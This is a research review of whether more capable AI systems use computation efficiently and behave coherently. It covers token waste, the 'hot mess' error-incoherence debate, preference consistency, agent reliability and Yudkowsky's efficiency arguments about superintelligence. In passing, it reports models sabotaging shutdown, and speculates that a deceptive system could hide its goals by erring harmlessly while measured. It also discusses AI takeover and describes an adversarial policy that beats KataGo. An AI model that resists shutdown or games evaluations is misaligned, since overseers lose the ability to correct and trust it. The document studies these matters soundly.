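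With the bonus doubled, the 7-billion-parameter model used 56% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than it did without a supervisor, compared with 44% fewer under the normal bonus. But its accuracy fell to 30.7%, from 56.7% under the normal bonus and 50% without a supervisor. More capable models also made poor supervisors without training. GPT-5.6-Luna cut token use on the same test by 59%, but accuracy fell to 30%. It tended to shorten the reasoning even on hard problems, where the trained supervisor usually let the reasoner continue.

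### Waste when tokens are free

If training rewards only right answers, a model isn't penalized for writing more. In the three-question example, a model with unlimited tokens and no penalty for using them should keep working even on the hopeless question, since every 1,000 tokens adds a percentage point to its chance of success. Waste depends on the agent's own goals, so if the model's only goal is to answer correctly, the extra tokens aren't wasted, even if the person paying for them disagrees. Long reasoning may therefore be due more to what developers rewarded than to the limits of the model's ability.

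Some evidence supports this explanation. *When2Think* (2026) compares versions of the Olmo-3 models that learned from worked examples with versions that developers trained further by rewarding good results. The further-trained versions used more tokens but were only modestly more accurate. The experiments that penalized token use fit the same pattern, as do those in which models called tools less once each call reduced their reward.

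The objection works well for verbose overthinking but less well for harmful overthinking, because a model that abandons a right answer fails at what its training rewarded. But harmful overthinking is waste only if the model had a better option. It couldn't just stop at the first right answer, and stopping once the answer stayed the same for two steps lowered accuracy. *MetaCtrl* provides stronger evidence of waste, because its supervisor raised the accuracy of two models while halving their reasoning. The way those models had been reasoning was therefore worse even if token use didn't matter.

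In the exams, every token a model used on one problem was unavailable for the others, and the prompt told the model to maximise its score within the budget. The models may have been trained on one problem at a time and kept the habits they learned there. That would explain the failure, but it would also mean they didn't adapt when tokens became scarce. A superintelligence that reliably used its computation well would have to adapt to constraints it had never met in training.

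### Whether stronger models waste less

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five related models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers. The larger models could handle much longer problems. By a rough estimate, the smallest could typically add about 26 numbers and the largest about 364. But the larger models didn't use systematically fewer tokens than the smaller ones when both got the same kind of problem right.

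Laber and colleagues suggest that training may not have rewarded shorter reasoning, or that the tasks can't be done much more briefly, since adding 300 numbers takes many steps however capable the model is. All five models had also learned from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned to match the length of its reasoning.

Other comparisons favour stronger models. *When2Think* finds more overthinking in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model than in the 32-billion-parameter one. GPT-5 was the most accurate and most efficient model in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 spatial puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging. The stronger models didn't reason more than the weaker ones overall, but they devoted more of their reasoning to hard puzzles. It isn't clear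 how much this helped, because most of the strongest models' failures came from misreading the screen.

More accurate models aren't always more economical, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) ranked 25 models on a set of logic problems by accuracy and by right answers per token. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, partly because both count right answers. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and used an average of 6,897 tokens per problem, while o3, an older OpenAI model, was right 89% of the time and used 5,869. Each additional right answer from GPT-5 therefore took about 34,000 extra tokens, which may or may not be worth it.

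The exam results are also hard to interpret. The weakest model used 51% of its tokens on problems it had failed with the large budget, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro used 18%. But a stronger model fails fewer problems, so it has fewer to waste tokens on. In the 20-problem exams, the two DeepSeek-V4 models seriously attempted only 23% and 29% of the problems, compared with an average of 40% for the open models.

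Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. *Exstill* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a programming test with 76% fewer output tokens. This comparison leaves out the computation per token, which usually rises with a model's size. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes half as many tokens as one with 7 billion may still use about five times as much computation.

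Together, these studies don't show whether greater capability makes a model more efficient. The stronger models also had different training, and some developers may have penalized them for using tokens. To separate the effects of capability and training, someone would have to train models of several sizes the same way, with and without a token penalty, and compare how much reasoning each wasted.

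People who expect AI systems to become efficient can point out that penalising long reasoning shortened it by between a quarter and a half, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and that companies that pay for computing have good reason to apply such a penalty. Sceptics can answer that nobody has shown efficiency arising without that pressure, and that models told to ration a budget did so badly. Omohundro predicts that a system able to change itself would begin to take into account how much computation its own thinking uses, even if it had never been trained to. These experiments don't test that prediction, because none of the models could change themselves.

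## Whether more capable systems behave more consistently

If capable agents come to serve one consistent goal, as Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect, then more capable systems should behave more consistently. In his 2023 "hot mess" theory, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. His main example is people, who are more intelligent than any other animal but want incompatible things, change their minds and undermine their own plans.

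Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey of fellow scientists. Some of them listed 60 AI models, living things, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. The second group judged how well each entity's behaviour fits a single utility function or a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He didn't tell either group what he was testing. Among the living things, AI models and organisations, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

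The survey measured the opinions of eleven people, who agreed much more about intelligence than about coherence. They may also have confused coherence with simplicity. A thermostat's behaviour is easy to explain with one goal because it does so little, while a crow may act for good reasons that observers can't work out.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein then helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether a model that gets something wrong makes the same mistake every time. They reasoned that a system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal would go wrong in a consistent way, while a confused one would go wrong differently on each attempt. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and split each model's error into two parts:

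error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the right one, and variance is the amount by which its answers differ from each other. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high has bias, and one that gives a different reading each time has variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

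It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its typical answer is right and all its errors are departures from that answer.

Because error-incoherence is a share, a better model can have a higher score:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The stronger model's answers vary less than half as much as the weaker model's. Its score is higher only because its bias has fallen even further.

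The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also fixed bugs in real software from SWE-bench and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The researchers did all this work in summer 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

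### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

The firmer of the two main findings in Hägele and colleagues' paper is that error-incoherence was higher on the questions the models reasoned about longest. It was also higher on software tasks that took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

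Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

A critic replied that this could be due to the questions and not the models. A question may have only one or two answers that a short argument could support, while a long argument could reach any of the options. Longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them. The comparison also can't show that reasoning longer makes a model inconsistent, since a model might reason longer when it is already unsure.

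Another result in the paper supports the second explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning caused incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. So it seems safer to treat long reasoning as a sign that a model's answer is unstable than as the cause of the instability.

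Extra computing also reduces inconsistent errors more easily than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the stronger model in the table averaged ten answers, its variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.004 and its total error from 0.05 to 0.014, a drop of 72%. The weaker model's error would fall by only 22.5%, from 0.40 to 0.31. Going from ten answers to a hundred would lower the stronger model's error by only another 0.0036, so an agent that weighed accuracy against computing use might well stop at ten.

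A superintelligence could choose how consistent to be, at least when it can attempt a problem several times and average the results before acting. It would tolerate some inconsistency where errors did little harm and remove more where they did a lot. Averaging is less useful for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 error-incoherence didn't rise with size even on the hardest questions.

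In the experiment where models imitated an algorithm, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the small models all failed in similar ways because they were too weak to follow the algorithm's path, not because they were aiming at something else. If so, their bias is not evidence of how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

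Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the paper's own data and found a more basic difficulty. When a model answers with a single letter, the measure comes very close to

error-incoherence = answers that differ from the model's most common answer ÷ answers that are wrong

If the most common answer is right, these two numbers are the same and the score is about 100%, however rarely the model slips. They demonstrated this by scoring some invented sets of nine answers with the original code:

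| Right answers | Answers choosing wrong option B | Answers choosing wrong option C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 94% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a higher score than one that picks at random. Hägele and colleagues also report a version of the measure based on squared distances, but it has the same problem, giving 89% and 11% for the first two rows.

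The same problem arises across whole tests. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time to six questions and is right seven times out of ten on the other four. It makes 72 errors, and 12 of them are departures from its usual answer, so it scores 17%. The large model is always right on six questions and right nine times out of ten on the other four. It makes only 4 errors, but all of them are departures from its usual answer, so it scores 100% even though it departs less often than the small model.

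Graham and colleagues therefore measured consistency in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. The same was true on GPQA.

Some of this improvement probably just reflects higher accuracy. On a question with four options, two answers from a model that is right 60% of the time can differ in up to 59% of cases, compared with at most 19% for a model that is right 90% of the time. The two papers are compatible, because larger models can vary less overall while a larger share of their remaining errors are occasional slips. For predicting what a system will do, how often it varies matters more than that share, and the larger models varied less.

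The finding about longer reasoning is harder to explain this way. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Being consistently wrong about more questions would tend to lower error-incoherence, but it rose.

### What follows for misaligned AI

The paper's conclusions about AI safety drew the most criticism. Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

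*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would score as 99.9% incoherent, but it would hardly ever fail, so the score would not be evidence that it couldn't pursue a goal. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to choose at random, and that the measure would count such play as noise.

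In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of this. The author wrote that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The research didn't cover how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt resemble each other. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

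The revisions that followed were modest. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" in many places, but its abstract still states that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". It also still argues that almost no dynamical systems act as optimisers. The critique had objected that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training gets models to do so. Hägele and colleagues changed the accompanying blog post more. They now describe the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, call the finding on long tasks their most robust, and have added a paragraph on the limits of their method.

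Another commenter defended the paper's reasoning. Some alignment theorists expect an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the goals its developers intended. Such a system would competently pursue unintended goals, so its failures should be consistent. Varied failures would count against this theory, though the commenter considered them extremely weak evidence. The critique's author wasn't persuaded, because a system hiding its goals could make harmless, varied mistakes while being measured. Error-incoherence is calculated from tasks with known right answers, and a deceptive system would have reason to do well on those.

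A further critic argued that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure:

- The model takes in an important fact early in a long task, but the fact loses its influence by the time the model acts.
- The model could have found the fact by asking a question or using a tool, but never looks.
- The model has all the facts and does the wrong thing anyway, because its values are wrong for that situation.

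The critic expects lost facts to account for most of the effect and suggests testing this by repeating the important fact just before the model acts, or by giving the model an explicit way to ask for information, and seeing which failures disappear. However, a model with the wrong values might do the same wrong thing every time, and its error would then count as bias, not variance. A model that loses track of facts or doesn't look for them is also using its computation inefficiently by its own standards, while a model with unusual values may be using it very well.

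### Relative and absolute coherence

Some of the disagreement comes from using "coherence" for two properties. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* proposed calling them relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the system can put together at all. The commenter thinks Google has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more.

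The commenter also gives the example of a growing child. A baby can do about five things, and it directs most of them towards getting fed when it is hungry and sleeping when it is tired. An adult has many more abilities and interests, many of them largely unrelated. Suppose the baby gets 9 of the 10 points of value it could get by arranging its actions perfectly, while the adult gets 600 out of 1,000. The adult achieves far more, but its relative coherence has dropped from 90% to 60%, and it misses 400 points instead of 1.

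This apparent growth in waste might not be real, since finding better arrangements takes computation. Imagine an agent with 100 skills that learns one more. It could now check whether the new skill works well with each of the other 100. If one pair in 50 is worth 5 points and each check uses computation worth 0.2 points, checking them all would use 20 points' worth of computation and gain 10 points on average. The agent should leave the pairs unchecked, even though it will probably miss something useful. If the computation for each check were worth only a quarter as much, all the checks together would use 5 points' worth, and the agent should do them all.

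Greater capability has opposing effects on relative coherence. As an agent gains skills, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of skills (100 skills make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900). But as thinking takes less computation, more of those combinations become worth checking. The second effect is not guaranteed to outweigh the first, so an agent could use its computation as well as possible at every stage and still become relatively less coherent.

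A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes having many unrelated goals, like someone who studies maths and takes up acrobatics, from working against oneself, like someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution without changing their approach. The survey's definition of coherence covered both, so it couldn't show whether intelligent things undermine themselves more or just want more things. The commenter also expects agents with open-ended goals to put more effort into coordinating their parts early on, because they have more to gain from it later.

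### Preferences in larger models

Research on AI models' preferences seems to support the idea that consistency grows with capability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of choices between two options. They fitted a Thurstonian model to these choices, which gives each option a utility with some random variation and predicts that the AI model will usually choose the option with the higher utility. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, the fit improved steadily as the AI models got larger, meaning that a single scale described the larger models' choices better.

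Later work casts doubt on how far this consistency extends. According to Graham and colleagues, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models by improving one of the options in a choice. Someone who prefers $10 to a book should also prefer $15 to that book, but models at every level of capability often failed such tests. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that stated preferences didn't predict how models behaved on real tasks. A scale that fits a model's answers to one type of question may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior elsewhere.

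A model with no preference can also look inconsistent when it is forced to choose. *Utility Engineering* included a comparison in which models had to choose between saving people from different countries. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. An agent with a gap in its preferences, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could answer a forced choice differently each day without contradicting itself.

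Unclear instructions have a similar effect. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) told models to finish a series of problems and to let themselves be shut down, and found that the models often sabotaged the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. The models may simply have resolved the conflict between the instructions differently on different attempts.

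Graham and colleagues tried to remove both causes by writing 175 short, clear questions that were important or had an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that one honest speaker could not hold at the same time. Across 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, the answers to each question contained an average of 1.06 positions, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

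The researchers chose these questions so that only glaring contradictions would count, and the questions match what developers train models to answer well. High scores therefore don't prove that the models are consistent in general. The study is more informative about versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained further on narrow material from earlier experiments, such as code with security flaws. The original GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers, but after training on flawed code, it averaged about 2.4 positions per question and described itself in incompatible ways when asked who it was.

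Some of the retrained models also got worse at maths, but others became inconsistent without getting worse at it. In one case, mixing ordinary examples into the narrow material restored the model's original consistency. A model's consistency can therefore change a lot while its size and measured ability stay the same, so differences in consistency between small and large models may partly reflect how carefully developers trained each one.

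### Agents on long tasks

One commenter on the critique called the hot mess theory "ridiculous", because AI companies are competing to build models that stay coherent for longer. The commenter had in mind the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

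An agent can't finish a long task if it keeps losing track of what it is doing, so these gains are evidence that models can follow a plan for longer. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, going from a 60-minute horizon to a 320-minute one would cut that chance from about 1.15% to 0.22%. But the same assumption implies that a model with a 320-minute horizon could do only about 5 minutes of work with 99% reliability.

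Time horizons also can't show whether failures are consistent. A model that always solves half of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same success rate as one with a 50% chance of solving each task. Researchers have to run the same model on the same task many times to tell the two apart.

Studies of whether more capable systems behave more consistently have reached different conclusions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs by four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, with an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per task. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that consistency often falls as models get larger, even though their safety and judgement of their own accuracy generally improve. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others, and the amount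 of computation they used varied widely between runs. An agent whose use of computation varies this much on the same task is unlikely to be using the right amount each time, unless it learns something different on each run.

How clearly a task is worded may affect consistency more than which model attempts it. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks that required tools. The details the agents passed to their tools were 28% less consistent on ambiguous requests than on clearly specified ones, a larger difference than the choice of model made. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, so an agent might avoid many of them by asking what an ambiguous request means before starting.

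An agent that repeats a task well does not necessarily serve one goal. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines whether an agent approaches different tasks in a similar way. The most capable systems in the study did so on both easy and hard tasks. As tasks got harder, the Llama model with 405 billion parameters became more consistent, while the one with 70 billion became less consistent. An agent can behave steadily each time it retries a task and still have no strategy that carries over to other tasks. Even a shared strategy might be only a working habit, such as acting quickly and checking little, that the agent applies to whatever goal it is given.

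## What the efficiency assumption predicts about a superintelligence

Measuring consistency requires running a system many times, which nobody can yet do with a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky tries to predict its behaviour from the mistakes people could spot in advance. He calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if it makes no error that the observer can systematically predict and chooses no plan worse than the best the observer can find. If capable agents stop wasting resources, as he and Omohundro expect, they might become efficient in this sense too.

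### Efficiency relative to an observer

The definition covers both beliefs and plans. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. Arbital gives the example of a superintelligence that doesn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. You shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning you did and would lower its estimate. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its plan always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan you can think of.

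The closest familiar example of epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are often wrong and sometimes fall sharply. But hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month, because traders who foresaw it would buy or sell until the price moved. Yudkowsky suspects that simple strategies that seem to make steady money, such as selling options, will sometimes lose everything they have gained.

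Companies' decisions are not efficient in the way share prices are. When a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had recognised as a mistake for years, its share price often jumps. The mistake lasted because traders couldn't make money by correcting it. To decide efficiently, a superintelligence would need a way to find and correct its own mistakes that worked as well as trading does for share prices.

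The nearest example of efficiency in plans is a chess program playing against an ordinary player. The program won't make any move that the player can recognise as a mistake, so if a move looks bad, the player should conclude that it is better than it looks. When experts have time to study the game, though, Yudkowsky doesn't think every move that looks like a mistake to them must be secretly clever. The same program can therefore be efficient relative to one observer and not to another.

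### Ruling plans out

Yudkowsky's standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will run its only machine until the machine wears out, which would yield 1 million paperclips. You notice that it could produce 1.8 million by first using the machine to build a second one. If the agent is efficient relative to you, it won't follow the first plan, unless your plan has a flaw you missed or the first plan is better than it looks.

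You can predict only that the agent's plan will have an expected yield at least as high as that of your best idea. You still can't predict that it will build a second machine, because it may have a plan that yields 50 million paperclips and that you would never have thought of. If you think of a better idea, you can raise your minimum estimate, but you can't predict which plan the agent will choose.

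As with waste, the better plan has to be available to the agent and serve its own goals. The agent also has to be able to think of every useful kind of plan that people can. An agent with no concept of a loan, for example, might miss a plan that a shopkeeper would see.

### Whether any predictable error could remain

A commenter on the Arbital entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It makes two assumptions:

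1. An AI corrects any bias that it knows it has.
2. A superintelligence is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors.

Under these two assumptions, the superintelligence would make no errors that people could predict. It could predict any error that a person could (the second assumption), and it would already have corrected any error it could predict (the first).

The second assumption is plausibly true on average, but the proof works only if it holds for every subject and against every person. Suppose that for each of 1,000 subjects, there is an independent 99.9% chance that the superintelligence predicts its own errors better than any human could. The chance that it does so for all 1,000 is then only about 37%. Defining a superintelligence as better than everyone at everything would make the assumption true, but then it would be unclear whether people will ever build one.

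People may also know facts that the superintelligence doesn't. Someone who has secretly taken half the coins out of a labelled jar can predict that a superintelligence relying on the label will overestimate how many are left.

The first assumption leaves out the effort of finding errors, and Omohundro accepts that this effort is not always worthwhile. Suppose about 100 of an agent's 1,000 types of estimate are biased, but looking for the biases would use more resources than correcting them would save. Those estimates will stay biased, and a person who happened to study one of the types might predict its error. The agent would be using its computation as well as possible without being efficient relative to that person.

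The errors left in such an agent should be mostly small ones, or ones that nobody has yet exploited.

### Whether safety arguments need efficiency

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. He takes it to mean roughly "smarter in every way", whereas people usually worry about systems that are smarter in some ways. A system that is brilliant at engineering and persuasion but a poor judge of wine could still be dangerous. Christiano concludes that efficiency is enough to produce many of the effects people discuss, but almost none of them require it. He also thinks that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

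A reply to Christiano's comment defends the efficiency assumption as a quick answer to forecasts in which a powerful AI makes choices a person could easily improve on. For example, AIs in some films lose because they fail to understand love or self-sacrifice, which wouldn't happen to an epistemically efficient AI. The reply concedes that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less. Christiano's point therefore holds for arguments that AI could be dangerous, but forecasts of what a superintelligence would do with its power often depend on efficiency.

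### Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth's sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky responds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that collects its light. If they left a hole for the light that reaches Earth, they would lose 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to give the money away.

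The paperclip inference applies here too. Collecting all the sunlight yields slightly more energy than collecting all but the share that reaches Earth. An efficient agent that has a use for the energy and doesn't care about Earth will therefore not leave a hole for Earth's light, even if the extra energy is tiny.

An easygoing superintelligence might stop at a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky replies that its developers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save effort. So his prediction is about the most ambitious systems people build, and others might behave differently.

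People could pay for their sunlight only if they produced more with it than a superintelligence could. The economic theory of comparative advantage doesn't remove this condition. It explains why a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade reduces the work needed to make the same amount of food from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the theory assumes that both countries continue to exist. Comparative advantage didn't protect horses after cars arrived, when a horse's work could be worth less than its food.

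Some readers suggested that a superintelligence might spare humans, the species that created it, to show any alien superintelligences it might one day meet that it doesn't betray its partners. They argued that this would take few of its resources. Another reader replied that humans have no special claim, since later AI systems could demand an Earth of their own on the same grounds.

Christiano argues in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence might care slightly about humans. He guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, so even a tiny preference for sparing humans would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend more than that on many causes, including respect for gods they don't believe in.

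Suppose an AI would give up at most a share w of its energy to keep Earth sunlit. If it is efficient, it will leave open the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth when w is above 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ and close it when w is below. W depends on what the AI wants, not on how efficient it is. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the argument that an AI would spare Earth because the solar system is large, and that an AI that cared about people could spare them even if the solar system were small.

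Even an AI that cared about humans might not preserve Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. Growing food takes much more, but an efficient agent that wanted only to keep people alive would look for a way that used less energy than lighting a whole planet. Soares adds that an AI might care about something similar to humans and replace humans with a version it liked better.

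How much sparing people would set an AI back also depends on its circumstances. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50%, and he thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die out. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but it could determine which side wins a war between AI systems.

Collecting sunlight may not be the most efficient plan. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that within 10,000 years, advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines and fuel. Its reasoning also starts from efficiency, since nothing else within four light-years has nearly as much material for building computers. If AI systems take the Sun apart, Earth will lose its light, and leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors would not prevent that.

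### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The efficiency assumption has also led people to predict that advanced civilisations would do almost nothing for a trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose this to explain why astronomers see no aliens, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They call it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

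The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of physics. The coldest surroundings generally available are the faint radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10²² bits. In about 1.4 trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have cooled the surroundings to a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. One joule could then erase around 10³⁰ times as many bits.

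Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by running reversibly, which means keeping enough information to undo each step. They still have to erase bits to correct occasional errors. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources now and save them. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, at the final temperature, Earth's mass-energy alone would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

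They acknowledge that practical gains would be smaller, and they don't claim that every civilisation would wait. A single civilisation that didn't wait would undermine the explanation, unless the others stopped it.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) accepts Landauer's principle but rejects the conclusion that a civilisation gains by waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this disorder must all go into the background radiation. But anything not already at maximum disorder can absorb it. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows from a hot object to a cold one can power the erasures and leave the disorder in the cold object. The number of bits it can erase depends on the difference between the two temperatures, not on the temperature of deep space.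 A civilisation loses nothing by erasing bits this way today instead of waiting.

Waiting would begin to pay only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues give a formula for what would happen then. If a store of matter has R times the temperature of the background, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

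R − 1 − ln R.

If the civilisation uses the store when R is 2, the formula gives 0.31. If it waits until the background has cooled enough to raise R to 100, the formula gives 94.4, about 300 times as much. So the original argument would hold in a worn-out universe but not in the present one. Until then, a civilisation has an extra reason to take over as much matter as possible, even matter that seems useless.

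One reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, was not convinced by the rebuttal and argued that stored heat always leaks, so the erasures are permanent and the civilisation loses the benefit of waiting after all. The same reader also objected to the aestivation hypothesis because starlight escaping today is probably lost for good. Another reader asked whether computation might be worth more if it comes sooner.

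Even the right temperature for computing is uncertain. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on how to look for alien computers, a civilisation that is short of matter should run its computers hot to get the most computation per second from each kilogram, while one that is short of energy should run them cold to get the most computation from each joule. Nobody can tell in advance which shortage a real civilisation would face.

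Anyone who accepted the original calculation would have seemed justified in predicting that efficient agents would wait. Careful researchers based the argument on a well-established physical law, but it contained an unstated assumption about where disorder can go. The paperclip inference includes an exception for plans with a flaw the observer missed. But observers can't tell when the exception applies, and they are most likely to miss a flaw in plans that depend on technology nobody has built.

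### Superhuman Go programs that people can beat

Go offers a direct test of whether a superhuman system makes errors that people can predict. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on fast home computers.

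The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring. Someone who knows this strategy can predict that KataGo's estimate is too high and can see a better move than the one it plays. KataGo is therefore neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient relative to that person, even though it plays superhuman Go.

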